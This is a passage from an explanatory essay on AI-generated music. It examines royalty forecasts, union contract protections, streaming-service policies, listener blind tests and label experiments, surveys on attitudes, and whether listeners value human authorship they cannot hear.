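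The prediction about music libraries is more plausible, because their customers have the least reason to insist on human musicians. Neither Deezer's figures nor Apple's can show whether it is right. If CISAC is right, the damage may be mostly in music that people hear without choosing it, and charts would not show it.

The growth of the record business doesn't prove the forecast wrong either. Recorded-music revenue rose by 6.4% in 2025, its eleventh consecutive year of growth, but that is record companies' income. CISAC was forecasting the income of songwriters and composers, including what they earn outside streaming. A label's revenue can rise while the people on its records earn less, because the label may spend less on sessions. The forecast is also for 2028, which is still more than a year away.

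CISAC had an interest in a high number because it wanted governments to make AI companies pay for training. Deezer took part in the study and sells AI detection software. Their interests are a reason to prefer measurements where we have them, though the forecast could still be right.

### Union contracts and services that withhold royalties

SAG-AFTRA's contract with the record labels protects singers in two situations. One is when a label wants a digital replica of a real singer's voice. SAG-AFTRA's *Artificial Intelligence Agreement* requires the label to get her clear consent before releasing it, in a separate document that describes the intended use. New consent normally covers only one project.

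A star's own contract determines her pay for the use of her digital replica. A session singer who gets no royalties receives at least three "sides" per project, where a side is the union's unit of pay for roughly one song, according to SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. for Sound Recordings* (2025). An album counts as a single project for purposes of consent, so a singer whose replica performs ten songs might get the minimum for three, though she can negotiate for more. If she disputes the consent, she can ask the label to stop distributing the track. If the label promptly tries to do so, it owes her nothing further.

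The other is when a label uses a synthetic voice that belongs to nobody and has to pay into the fund for performers. The fund is a sensible solution because nobody can say which singer would have got the job. It also slightly reduces what the label saves by using a synthetic voice.

This part of the contract has a gap, however. The label has to pay only if the synthetic voice replaces singers it would have hired under the contract and if US copyright law protects the recording. The Copyright Office holds that prompts alone don't make anyone an author. Read literally, the contract makes a label pay for a synthetic singer with a human band, but perhaps not for a song generated entirely from a prompt, which replaces the band as well. A label might still prefer to have a copyright and pay the fund, because anyone could copy the unprotected song.

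The contract binds only the companies that have signed it, so it doesn't apply to a shop owner with a Suno subscription or to someone like Jones working on her own. It expires on 31 December 2026, and the parties have agreed to reopen the AI terms then. A duty to bargain over synthetic vocals that a label licenses for use in another medium, such as a film, ends the same day.

Instrumental musicians have a different union, the American Federation of Musicians, with more than 80,000 members. In October 2026 it launched a campaign called "Human Made, Human Paid" before new talks with Universal, Sony, Warner and Disney's label. Labor Heritage Foundation's *‘Human Made, Human Paid’* (2026) lists the campaign's demands, including the right to refuse AI training on members' music, proper credit, and payment when labels license recordings to AI companies. Law360's *Musicians Say UMG, Warner Stiffed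 Them On AI Licensing* reports that the union has also sued Universal and Warner, alleging that they broke their existing labour agreement by licensing recordings to two AI companies without paying the musicians.

Payment for training would give players some income from recordings they have already made, but it wouldn't bring back lost bookings. A guitarist could receive a cheque because a model was trained on her playing, and still lose next year's sessions to that model. A young player with few recordings would receive almost nothing.

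Streaming services can protect the royalty pool more directly. In the example above, Tidal's rule against paying for fully AI-generated tracks would return the last $3,050 to human recordings. The rule would also leave Jones unpaid when genuine fans play her songs, which may be part of why they subscribed. Bandcamp, where fans buy music directly from artists, bans AI-generated tracks.

Deezer refuses to pay for fraudulent streams but still pays for genuine plays of AI recordings. In July 2026 it also promised to delete AI tracks directly linked to fraud and AI tracks that nobody had played for six months. Deleting unplayed tracks doesn't help musicians' incomes, because a track without plays earns nothing from the pool. Deezer's approach seems fairer than Tidal's while genuine AI listening is this low. If such listening reached 10% or 20%, human musicians would have a much stronger reason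 to ask for Tidal's rule.

### Whether AI makes the market bigger

People who are optimistic about AI music say it will add to the market instead of dividing it. They expect that more people will make songs, the companies behind the generators will pay for licences, and listeners will have more to enjoy. Clarkson seems to hold a similar view, since she said there can be an appetite for both human and AI music.

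The record business is growing. Besides the rise in total revenue, KBC reports 837 million paid streaming subscriptions and a 13.7% increase in vinyl sales. These figures count against the most pessimistic prediction, that a flood of AI songs would quickly ruin the business. But the growth began years before Suno existed, so AI can't explain much of it.

If AI recordings take 0.3% of the streaming pool, the pool has to grow by about 0.3% for human recordings to earn what they did before. If they take 2%, it has to grow by just over 2%. At CISAC's 20%, human recordings would receive $800,000 of every $1,000,000, and the pool would have to grow by a quarter to make up the difference. The fair comparison is with what musicians would have earned without AI, so the growth has to come from AI itself, for example from people who subscribe because they want to hear Xania Monet. The business grows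 by 6% a year, which would easily cover the first two losses, but ordinary growth in subscriptions doesn't count because it would have happened anyway.

AI probably expands the music market most among people who would not have hired a musician. A man who generates a song for his mother's birthday creates a new song, and part of his Suno subscription may now go to record companies that license their music. The same is true of a small charity that adds AI music to videos it used to publish without any. The optimists are right about these users, and there may be very many of them.

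A bigger market can still leave some musicians without work, as the growth of sound film did to cinema orchestras. Jones, the labels with licensing deals and the owners of popular catalogues could earn more from AI music while demo singers and library composers earn less. Those singers and composers would benefit from a larger market only if some of the new money reached them, and the unions are still negotiating over that.

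## What listeners can hear and what they value in human music

Figures on jobs and royalties can't show whether music is losing what Clarkson called "the human element". She didn't explain the phrase in the published quotations. It could mean at least four things, and each needs different evidence.

| What "the human element" may mean | An example | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| A quality in the sound | A singer's breath before a high note | Blind tests, where listeners don't know who made the recording |
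| A person's experience behind the song | Telisha Jones's grief for her father | Experiments that change the story behind a song but not the sound |
| A bond with a performer | Fans who have followed Clarkson since *American Idol* | What people replay, share and pay for over months or years |
| Human effort | The years it takes to learn to sing well | Experiments that change how much work listeners think a song took |

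A song can have some of these and lack others. "How Was I Supposed to Know?" comes from real grief but has no human singer. When a session singer performs a chatbot's lyrics, the breath and effort are real, but nobody lived through what the words describe. The sound is the easiest of the four to test, though it may not be what Clarkson had in mind.

### Blind listening tests

*Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025), one of the most careful recent tests, played people pairs of songs and asked which one was AI. The AI songs came from a Reddit forum where Suno users post their work, so the researchers hadn't made them for the test. The human songs came from a 2019 collection of work by independent artists, compiled before Suno existed. The researchers kept only the 308 listeners who recognised Beethoven's Fifth in a final check and didn't already know any of the other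 songs, which left 1,232 answers.

When the researchers paired songs at random, listeners who picked one of the two were right about which was AI-generated 53% of the time, which is no better than chance. When the two songs were very similar, they were right 66% of the time, and 75% if the songs had lyrics. Similarity probably helps because someone comparing a metal track with a pop track mostly notices the genre, while someone comparing two similar rock songs notices the singing and production. In their comments, listeners mentioned voices more than anything else. People who had played an instrument for over ten years and people who already knew about AI music did better.

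These percentages leave out the 43% of answers in which listeners said that both songs were AI, that neither was, or that they couldn't tell. If we count those as misses, listeners found the AI song about a third of the time (60% of the remaining 57%). Someone who hears one song on the radio has a harder task, because they have nothing to compare it to and no hint that it might be AI. The Suno songs were from February 2025 or earlier, so songs from the company's newer models are probably harder to detect.

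Listeners are worse at identifying AI music when it has no vocals. James O'Donnell of *MIT Technology Review* generated a sample in each of 12 genres, found similar songs by people and asked his newsroom to tell them apart. The average score was 46%, according to Longreads' *AI Is Coming for Music, Too* (2025), and for some genres, especially instrumental ones, his colleagues were wrong more often than right. Musical training doesn't help much. Chang and Jing played 18 melodies to 71 trained listeners, who had to decide whether a person, an AI or both together had written each one. They correctly identified 45% of the human melodies, compared with the 33% expected from guessing, and their answers for the other melodies were close to random. But the study tested one composer's own melody generator, not Suno.

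Listeners sometimes hear a difference between human and AI music but misjudge which is which. For *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025), Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri recruited 152 people to hear four one-minute instrumentals, two calm and two upbeat. Suno made one of each, and in-house composers at Myndstream, a wellness-music company where Ray Chaudhuri works, wrote the others, according to MIT Media Lab's *What Listeners Feel vs. What They Say*. For the calm pair, 80.4% took the human piece for AI and 76.5% took the AI piece for human. People who heard no difference would have been right about half the time, so these listeners evidently heard one. The study used only one calm piece of each kind, though, so the result may be specific to that pair.

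Listeners can also find AI songs more realistic than human ones. *Melody or Machine* (2025) describes a website where visitors hear two songs without knowing their source and vote for the more "realistic" one. The researchers rank the results with Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Songs from the generators Riffusion and Udio ranked above songs by people. The newer set of Udio songs scored 1,093 and an older set 887, so the newer songs should win about 77% of votes between the two. Polished singing may strike voters as realistic, even though real singers are often less polished.

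If the human element is a quality in the sound, most people can't reliably hear it, except perhaps in a voice when they have a similar song to compare. A more hopeful view is that a quality isn't lost if a machine can reproduce it. Clarkson would probably find that unsatisfying, which suggests she meant something else.

### What the 97% figure measured

The best-known result is that 97% of people can't tell AI music from human music. It comes from a survey of 9,000 adults in eight countries, which Ipsos ran for Deezer from 6 to 10 October 2025 and Wendel announced for Deezer. Respondents heard two AI songs and one real song and had to judge whether each was fully AI-generated, and 97% "failed". The result surprised 71% of them, and 52% felt uncomfortable that they couldn't tell.

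The scoring was harsh. O'Brien points out in *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music* that the 97% includes everyone who didn't judge all three songs correctly, even people who got two right.

Someone who hears no difference and tosses a coin for each song will get all three right one time in eight (½ × ½ × ½ = 12.5%). If all 9,000 people had guessed this way, 87.5% would have failed and about 1,125 would have passed. Only about 270 passed, far fewer than chance would produce, and an inability to hear the difference can't explain that by itself.

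People may assume that most music is human. If they heard no difference and called each song AI one time in five, their chance of identifying the two AI songs and the real one correctly would be 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 3.2%, almost exactly the pass rate Deezer reported. The choice of songs may also have misled them. All three were rock, and the real one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025). A listener could have heard a clear difference but mistaken the 55-year-old recording for AI and the other two for human, getting all three wrong.

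Even good listeners would often fail this test. Someone who judges each song correctly 70% of the time would get all three right only about a third of the time (0.7³ = 34%). The share of correct answers for each song would be much more informative than the pass rate, which shows only that very few people judged all three of these rock songs correctly. Deezer also sells detection software, which people have more reason to want if they doubt they can hear the difference.

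### The same music with a different label

To find out whether people care who made a song, which blind tests can't show, researchers play everyone the same music and vary what they say about its maker. Any difference in the ratings then comes from what listeners believe about who made it.

In *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025) tested how labels affect listeners, using 76 AI-generated instrumentals in 15 styles, from bossa nova to doom metal. They divided 178 people into three groups, telling one that AI had composed the music, telling another that it came from film soundtracks, and asking the third to guess. Average liking was 2.87 out of 5 with the AI label and 3.15 with the soundtrack label. Some of this modest difference may be because "soundtrack" is flattering, since a film-maker has presumably chosen the piece. The emotions people reported were about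 equally intense with either label. People's general attitude to AI was a better predictor of how much they liked the music than their personality or musical taste.

This last finding complicates the usual interpretation of label experiments. If people who dislike AI give lower scores to anything labeled as AI, those scores may reflect their opinion of the technology and be weak evidence of what they value in human musicians.

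Other experiments found no drop in ratings. *An "AI" label fails to trigger negative bias* (Hedrih, 2025) describes a small study in Singapore, in which 64 people rated AI-generated pop songs no worse when they were labelled as AI, and slightly higher on feelings such as happiness and awe.

Unlike most earlier experiments, *Moral echoes* (Fleckenstein, Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues, 2026) tested songs with singers. The researchers gave 400 British and American listeners a short description of either a musician or an AI model, then played them a song in Norwegian, which none of them understood. Ratings for liking, beauty and feeling moved did not differ significantly between the human and AI descriptions. But the study could easily have missed a modest effect. With a neutral description, songs attributed to AI scored about 4 points lower for liking on a 100-point scale, and the plausible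 range was from 10 points lower to 2 points higher. Every song also used an AI voice clone, which may have made those presented as human less convincing.

He and Sun (2026), in *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music*, reviewed 18 listener studies and concluded that labeling music as human-made or AI-made affects considered judgments, such as liking and quality, more consistently than immediate emotions. Genre seems to matter too. In one set of experiments they describe, an AI label lowered people's liking for classical pieces but had little effect on their liking for electronic ones, probably because listeners already expect machines in electronic music.

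Willingness to pay is a stricter test of what listeners value than a rating. Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026), in *When Music is Made by AI*, ran an experiment with 1,248 German-speaking fans of pop and electronic dance music. People who didn't know the source liked the AI songs slightly better than the human ones and valued them equally. When the researchers disclosed that songs were AI-made, people were less keen to hear them again and less willing to pay for them. Pop listeners account for most of this effect, according to the researchers' summary, *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (2026). In their separate study of dance music alone, the label made no difference. Clarkson mostly makes pop, so her listeners may be among those who care more about whether a song is AI-made.

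In experiments like these, researchers choose what people hear, whereas in real life listeners can skip a song or look for another. The University of Dayton's *Listeners say they hate AI music* (2026) comes closer to testing free choice. Andrew Edelblum and his student Joshua Poe found that 88% of consumers preferred human-made music in the abstract. Within 60 seconds of listening, people rated a song as highly with an AI label as with a human one. But they were still 15–25% less willing to endorse AI music, for example by replaying it, looking up the artist or sharing it.

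The dislike therefore seems to persist mainly in what people are willing to do for a song. That matters commercially because musicians build careers on listeners who come back and tell their friends. But people were only saying what they would do in the future. Testing whether the effect lasts would require putting a prominent label on real songs for half the users of a streaming service and counting users' plays for several months.

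### Experience, effort and the bond with a singer

A listener who sees an AI label on a song learns that nobody sang it, nobody lived through its story, and it may have taken a minute to make. If the listener rates the song lower, the rating can't show which of these they minded.

People may be more likely to imagine a story while listening to music if they are told a human composed it. Wu and Holmes (2026), in *Is there a "mind" behind the music?*, played 300 Americans eight short piano pieces, four by composers such as Mozart and Beethoven and four by the AI program AIVA. The researchers labelled each piece "Human" or "AI", sometimes wrongly, and asked listeners whether they had imagined a story. Listeners had imagined one 57% of the time with the human label and 50% with the AI label, regardless of who had really composed the piece. The stories were also slightly less engaging under the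 AI label. Listeners rated the AI-labelled pieces as trying less to express something, which may be why they imagined stories less often.

The effect is small, but it's probably the best evidence for Clarkson's phrase, because it concerns what happens in listeners' heads during a song and not just their opinion of it afterwards. It also shows that the effect depends on listeners believing the composer was human, so even a piece by Mozart gets no benefit if it's labelled as machine-composed.

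Fleckenstein and colleagues also described some makers of the Norwegian songs as immoral, such as a folk-pop singer who had bullied young artists. These descriptions lowered liking by about 8 points out of 100, more than describing the maker as AI did. The effect was similar whether the maker was a person or an AI model, so people can judge a song by its background even without a human singer.

Effort is harder to isolate. A better experiment would play the same song to several groups and tell each a different story about how it was made. One group would hear that a woman spent a month on the words and generated the music, another that she clicked a button, and a third that a band wrote and recorded it in ten minutes. If the first group liked the song as much as the third, it would mean that listeners care more about the life behind a song than about who performed it, which would be good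 news for Jones.

The bond with a performer matters most to somebody like Clarkson, and laboratory experiments reveal the least about it. Her fans know her voice, her talk show and something of her life, and a one-minute clip by a stranger can't reproduce that. According to He and Sun, nobody has established whether AI music can support long-term attachment. The fan letters to Xania Monet suggest that a bond can at least begin with a fictional singer, though we don't know how many people would have written if they had known she was fictional.

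### What people say in surveys

Deezer and Ipsos repeated their survey in 2026, again with 9,000 people in eight countries. Wendel published the results on 17 November:

- 80% want labels on AI music, including AI-assisted music.
- 69% think fully AI-generated music threatens artists' livelihoods.
- 60% don't want fully AI-generated tracks on the major charts alongside human ones, compared with 52% a year earlier.
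- 74% of music streaming users don't think they have any fully AI-generated tracks in their playlists.

Deezer compares that last figure with the 57% who do have such tracks, but that 57% is of its new subscribers, not of the people surveyed. If the two groups were alike, at least 31% of users would have an AI track without realising it (74 + 57 − 100). The groups may well differ, because people who move their playlists between services probably have larger collections than most and so are more likely to have an AI track.

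The chart question comes closest to a public vote on Clarkson's proposal. Schwarzkopp reports that in Germany, only 6% wanted AI songs to chart on equal terms, 24% would allow them with a clear label, 27% wanted separate AI charts, and 33% wanted them on no chart. The last two add up to 60%, the same as the figure for all eight countries, so Deezer's number probably combines them too. If Germany is typical, most people agree with Clarkson that AI shouldn't compete, but only about a quarter want the separate chart she suggested. A larger share would keep AI songs off the charts entirely, which is less welcoming than her proposal.

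People also distinguish between uses of AI. Across the eight countries, 54% found it unacceptable for their favourite artist to create a full track with little human involvement, while 45% accepted AI for producing, mixing or mastering. In Germany, 57% objected to a favourite act using a voice that isn't its own. Many listeners seem to care more about whether a human did the singing and writing than the mixing.

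Deezer has an interest in these answers. It announced its filter for fully AI-generated songs on the same day, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Deezer to Launch AI Music Filter* (2026), and it presents itself as the service that does the most about the problem. Asking people about "100% AI-generated music" that "threatens the livelihood" of artists also makes it easy for them to agree.

Surveys by others had similar results, though not all of their sponsors are neutral. About a third of the people in Luminate's survey were indifferent to AI music, as Michigan Public reports, but the rest were more often uncomfortable than comfortable. On one question, news247awareness' *Interest in AI-Assisted Music Declines* (2026) reports that 35% were very uncomfortable, 15% somewhat uncomfortable, 27% indifferent and 14% somewhat comfortable. Luminate has less to gain from a worried public than Deezer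 does, although it also now identifies AI music for its customers. The Dayton researchers, who sell no such service, found the strongest preference for human music. So listeners do dislike AI music, even if Deezer's wording exaggerates how much.

### Whether there is an appetite for both

Clarkson predicted that people will always want human music, "but there can be an appetite for both". Her prediction about human music looks safe for now. Besides the 88% in the Dayton research, 54% of people in the Nordic countries would prefer a streaming subscription with only human-made music, according to Interspace Music's *Nordic Digital Music Survey 2026*, but only 21% would pay more for it. This preference may not help musicians much if people won't pay for it, though subscribers could reasonably feel that they were already paying for human music.

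Surveys and listening behavior give different answers about what people value in human music. In Deezer's 2026 survey, 61% of streaming users said they would listen to a fully AI-generated song at least once, out of curiosity, while 43% said they would skip one. The figures total more than 100%, so some people gave both answers. Being curious about an AI-generated song is not quite the same as wanting to listen to AI music, and the 61% was down from 66% in 2025.

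People listen to AI music less than either answer might suggest, since AI recordings probably get less than 1% of genuine plays. Luminate also tracked acts such as Xania Monet, Breaking Rust and Cain Walker, whose streams rose sharply around the time Suno released a better model in September 2025. Such acts often lost their listeners soon after the first burst of interest, which fits the Dayton finding that people enjoy an AI song without wanting to follow the artist. But many human acts also fade after one song gets attention, so the decline would be stronger evidence if compared with figures for new human singers with similar publicity.

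Surveys miss people's liking for AI music that they take to be human. In the Myndstream study, 32 of the 34 people who preferred the calm AI piece thought a person had composed it. Chang and Jing's listeners gave higher ratings to melodies they believed were human, even when all the melodies were AI-generated. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen and Zhu, 2026) found the same pattern for pictures, with 11,123 people. Those most hostile to AI art still chose an AI picture as their favourite 47% of the time, and they were more likely than others to believe a human had made it.

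It isn't clear whether people like a song more because they think a human made it, or assume a human made it because they like it. Either way, someone can sincerely say she wants only human music and still be happy with a playlist that includes AI music.

Clarkson is therefore right that there *can* be an appetite for both AI and human music, in the sense that people enjoy how AI music sounds. There is less support for her view if she meant that each would have an audience of similar size that knows what it is listening to.

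### Whether a difference that nobody hears can matter

Someone could look at the blind tests and conclude that the human element is a superstition. The argument runs like this:

1. A recording is valuable to a listener because of the experience of hearing it.
2. If two recordings sound the same to her, she has the same experience.
3. So it makes no difference to her which of them a person made.

The second premise is false as stated, because what we believe about a song affects how we hear it. In Wu and Holmes's experiment, people heard identical music but imagined fewer stories when they thought it came from AI.

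A defender of the argument can repair it by adding that the listener must also believe the same thing about both recordings. An AI song with a convincing fake biography would then be as good as a human one, provided nobody ever found out. This version is harder to refute with experiments because it's about whether the truth about who made a song matters apart from its effects on listeners.

Most people act as if it matters where a work came from, even when they can't hear the difference. Milli Vanilli's records sounded the same after the scandal as before it, and the duo still lost their Grammy. A letter from a friend means less if it turns out that a company wrote it, even if every word is kind. We usually think the person who received it was deceived and never got what she wanted, not that she was fine until she found out. A listener who cries at a song about a dead father can reasonably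 care whether he was real. In Jones's case he was, although no person sang the song.

This defence depends on what the listener wants, and buyers of background music rarely care about the musician's life story. Some of the preference for human music may also be prejudice. If a man enjoys a song for a month and stops listening as soon as he learns that AI made it, he might be responding to a real loss, or he might just dislike AI companies. Researchers can't tell which from the label experiments.

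But the defence doesn't depend on everyone having good reasons. People are allowed to care how something was made, as they do with free-range eggs, which many of us couldn't identify by taste. Clarkson said on the podcast that "you have to be able to differentiate", but listeners can't reliably hear the difference between human and AI music, so on this evidence they will need a label.
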